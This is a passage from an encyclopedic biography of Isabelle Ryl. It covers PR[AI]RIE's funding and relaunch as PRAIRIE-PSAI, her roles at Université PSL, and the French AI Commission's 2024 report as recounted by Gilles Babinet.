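According to the report, the four institutes had 150 chairs, 48 of them at PR[AI]RIE. Its other results are Inria's estimates for the whole network: more than 500 researchers over four years, nearly 500 funded doctoral students and postdocs, and more than 13,000 people trained each year. Inria coordinated the programme and hosted PR[AI]RIE, so these figures are not independent, and they measure activity more than scientific quality. The auditors did not publish a separate assessment of PR[AI]RIE or of Ryl's management.

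### From PR[AI]RIE to PRAIRIE-PSAI

The 3IA label gave way to a new programme, IA Cluster, for which the four institutes had to apply again. Ryl led PR[AI]RIE's bid. ANR's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster* sets out the timetable, except for the public announcement, which David (2024), in *The PR[AI]RIE*, dates to 21 May:

- 15 June 2023: the agency publishes the call.
- 28 September 2023: the four 3IA institutes submit full applications.
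- 30 October 2023: after hearings, the evaluation committee approves two and asks the other two to revise their plans.
- 19 December 2023: the committee finishes with the 3IA institutes.
- 5 March 2024: the state asks the surviving applicants for new information because it has cut the budget.
- 23 April 2024: the reviewers give their final approval.
- 21 May 2024: Macron announces nine winners, including all four 3IA institutes.
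- 4 November 2024: the prime minister's decision receives its signature.

The agency does not name the two institutes that had to revise their plans. Six of the sixteen committee members, including Russell, now co-chair, had sat on the 2019 jury, so several were judging institutes they had helped to select. This time the rules on conflicts of interest are public. A member with a conflict could not see the application concerned and had to leave the room during the discussion.

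The state cut the programme from 500 million euros over seven years to 360 million over five. The yearly amount barely changed, at about 72 million, so in effect the state removed the last two years. The auditors had complained that four years was too short, but the clusters got only five.

PR[AI]RIE still received the largest of the nine awards, 75 million euros, which gives PRAIRIE-PSAI 15 million a year. In 2019, the same sum covered four institutes for four years, an average of a little under 5 million a year for each. Private partners, including Facebook France and GE Healthcare, add 33%. This is above the required 20%, though only the Toulouse cluster has a lower rate. If the percentage refers to the state grant, it comes to about 25 million euros.

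Université PSL has replaced Inria as leader of the institute, with the same four partners as before: Université Paris Cité (the successor to the Université de Paris), the CNRS, Inria and Institut Pasteur. PSAI stands for Paris School of AI, and teaching is a much larger part of the plan. Université PSL's *IA Cluster* promises courses from the bachelor's degree to the doctorate, a wider range of subjects, including the humanities and the arts, and 50 new technology companies by 2030. Institut Curie mentions a 150-million-euro investment fund to back the companies.

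One of the new courses is a two-year master's taught in English. It combines machine learning and data science with law, economics, philosophy and political science (Poibeau, 2025, *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society*). Ryl argues on a Université PSL page that students need a solid scientific grounding because AI changes so quickly that they must learn to keep up with it as well as learn what exists now.

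Université PSL has given two dates for the launch, September 2025 in its news item and September 2024 in a French recruitment notice. The state committed no money to the clusters until November 2024. Ryl spoke as director at the institute's launch event on 12 June 2025, and the guests included the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Michael Jordan. PRAIRIE's *PR[AI]RIE–PSAI is officially launched!* (2025) thanks Google DeepMind, GE HealthCare, Hermès, Meta and Square Management for their support.

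The state was slow to fund the nine clusters and had paid out 61 million of the 360 million euros by the end of June 2025. The Cour des comptes sees a deeper problem in the money going mostly to temporary jobs. A new degree needs permanent teachers, and a fixed-term competitive grant can't pay for them. The state had planned a further 40 million euros for chairs at universities that created permanent posts, but postponed this funding to the next phase of the strategy.

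Recruitment at PRAIRIE-PSAI in 2026 fits that description. Université PSL advertised for ten AI fellows to start by September on three-year contracts. These are paid research posts, unlike the fellowships at Institut Curie. Adding ten young researchers is useful, but it doesn't answer the auditors' question about who will teach the courses after the grant ends. The research agency was due to measure the clusters' first results in 2026, but none for PRAIRIE-PSAI have turned up so far.

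### Ryl's posts at Université PSL

Ryl joined the leadership of Université PSL while the second bid was still under review. The board approved her appointment as vice-president for AI on 14 March 2024 and she started the next day, according to Université PSL (2024). Her conference biography gives a January date, but the university's own account is better evidence because it includes the date of the vote. The vice-presidency was new, and it made sense for the institute because Université PSL was about to replace Inria as its lead institution.

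Her title has since changed to AI adviser to the president. Université PSL's *Governance* no longer lists a vice-president for AI, and the university has given neither a date nor a reason for the change. The most likely explanation is a change of president. Alain Fuchs was president when the institute won its award in 2024, and El Mouhoub Mouhoud had succeeded him by the launch in June 2025. Other posts changed too. The board had appointed Sabine Cantournet vice-president for education on the same day as Ryl, and she is now responsible for the ecological transition.

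The new title may mean less formal authority within the university, but Université PSL still lists her as the institute's director and names her as head of both the Paris School of AI and the wider PRAIRIE-PSAI cluster. Alexandre Allauzen, the current vice-president for academic affairs, is also a member, and Pierre Senellart, the current vice-president for digital infrastructure, holds one of its chairs.

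## Advice to the French government, public statements on AI, and honours

Ryl began advising the French government in June 2018, when she joined the Innovation Council (Conseil de l'innovation), an interministerial body according to Université PSL. She took over PR[AI]RIE a few months later. A Mines Paris executive education page for a course starting in October 2026 still lists her as a council member, but its biography is probably out of date, since Université PSL describes her membership as past.

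She sat on the council while PR[AI]RIE was competing for the 3IA label, and five years later on the French AI Commission while the institute was applying for its second grant. Separate panels judged the applications, but she was still advising the state on policy while running an institute that depended on state money. This overlap is hard to avoid when a government wants advice from people who know the field, but it is relevant when the advice is to spend more on research.

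### The AI Commission

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up the Commission in September 2023 as a committee on generative AI. Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired it. The members included Ryl and Gilles Babinet, vice-president of the National Digital Council.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered its report, with 25 recommendations, on 13 March 2024. The introduction to the English version, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), presents AI as a field that dates from the 1950s and is already part of everyday life, and generative AI as a major turning point.

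The two chairs discussed their conclusions with Parliament's office for science and technology assessment on 26 March, at the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Babinet had already described the report to Paris city councillors on 20 March, and the transcript is in Ville de Paris' *La gouvernance nationale et locale de l'IA* (2024). He picked out what he considered the main measures:

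- **Public debate:** a nationwide discussion of AI, which was the first recommendation and came from the National Digital Council.
- **Training:** a much larger effort to teach people new skills.
- **Work:** an observatory to track how employers use AI and which practices turn out well.
- **Government:** central coordination of the state's digital systems, a strong digital identity, and an end to the disorder in its data centres and cloud services.
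- **Money:** more support for research, a fund of 10 billion euros in the short term and 25 billion in the medium term, and a permanent source of finance after that.

Babinet explained the first of these from experience. The National Digital Council had organised about a hundred local debates, and he had held three informal ones in villages in the south-east during his summer holiday. People told him they feared for their jobs, their independence and the environment, and feared an Orwellian state. Many thanked the organisers once someone had explained how the technology works. On training, he compared France with Finland, where about 4% of the population had taken a free online course on AI. The French equivalent had reached about 0.5%.

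He was speaking for both the National Digital Council and the Commission, and it isn't always clear which one he meant by "we". For example, he called for ordinary citizens to help govern, and perhaps design, the algorithms the state uses. He compared this to the Swiss army, in which citizens serve. This proposal may have been the Council's and not the Commission's.

### Paying for it

Babinet wanted pension funds to be the permanent source of finance. This is contentious in France, where today's workers mostly pay for today's pensioners and there is no large pool of retirement savings to invest. He argued that the four countries that invest the most in their digital economies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Israel) all have such funds. He also argued that the money would be steady, because no government could withdraw it overnight, and that citizens would know their savings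 supported the sector.

By his figures, the United States invests four times as much per person as France and has five times as many people, so it invests twenty times as much in total. This doesn't show that pension funds caused the gap, because the four countries differ from France in many other ways.

Some members of the Commission hesitated for a long time over including the idea because they feared critics would call them heartless free-marketeers. Babinet said he had fought for it. He did not expect Parliament to adopt it soon after the recent conflict over pension reform, and only wanted the debate to begin.

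He also admitted that the call for more research money came at a bad time, as public spending was falling. The state had just cut the budget of the IA Cluster programme, to which Ryl's institute, PR[AI]RIE, was applying.

### The dispute over risk

A published counter-report accuses the Commission of neglecting AI's risks. Babinet's talk gives the charge some support, though it was not a reply to the report.

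Babinet told the councillors that experts were deeply divided. Some, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had called for a moratorium, while others thought a pause absurd and wanted the benefits quickly. Babinet counted himself among the optimists but said it was hard to take a side. He thought that until the question was settled, governments should start regulating the technology and help as many people as possible understand it.

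This is a reasonable position under uncertainty, but the measures Babinet then described do little about the dangers that worry Bengio and Hinton. Public debate and training may reduce fear, and an observatory may detect harm to workers, but none of the three would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. He also described the public's more extreme fears about the future as largely fantasy, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the experts had not settled the matter.

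He did take one technical problem seriously, the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reached a decision. He expected public services to adopt such systems anyway because they need the productivity. He noted that much simpler systems, such as the one that allocates university places, had already provoked protests because people could not see how they worked.

His talk is still weak evidence about the report as a whole. He was choosing from 25 recommendations for an audience interested in city government, and may have left out the ones most relevant to safety.

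Babinet also had reservations about the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. He called it absurd to classify models by their number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Mireille Clapot, a member of Parliament who spoke at the same hearing, thought the Act struck the best balance between regulation and innovation, and welcomed that it matched the rules to the level of risk.

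### Ryl's own statements

The report is a collective text, and it is not known which parts Ryl worked on or where she stood on pension funds or a moratorium. Babinet did not mention her in his account of the Commission's work.

At PR[AI]RIE's opening in 2019, Ryl spoke about research that benefits society, and in later comments on teaching she spoke about the need for a solid scientific grounding. Neither amounts to a position on AI safety or regulation. She also discussed AI on France Inter in December 2023, while the Commission was working, and on France 24 in May 2024, after it reported. Those interviews are a better source for her views on risk than a text she signed with others.

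### Honours

Ryl is a knight of the Legion of Honour, France's highest order of merit. Knight is the lowest of its five ranks. Université PSL lists the honour without a date or reason.

She has also appeared on a list of 100 people in digital technology, which the PRAIRIE Institute announced without giving the list's name or year. The institute said the list honours innovators and thinkers who help make society more efficient, resilient, fair and sustainable, and took her inclusion as recognition that its research drives innovation. That is a generous reading, because the list honours individuals, who can be included for their ideas or choices as well as their achievements.
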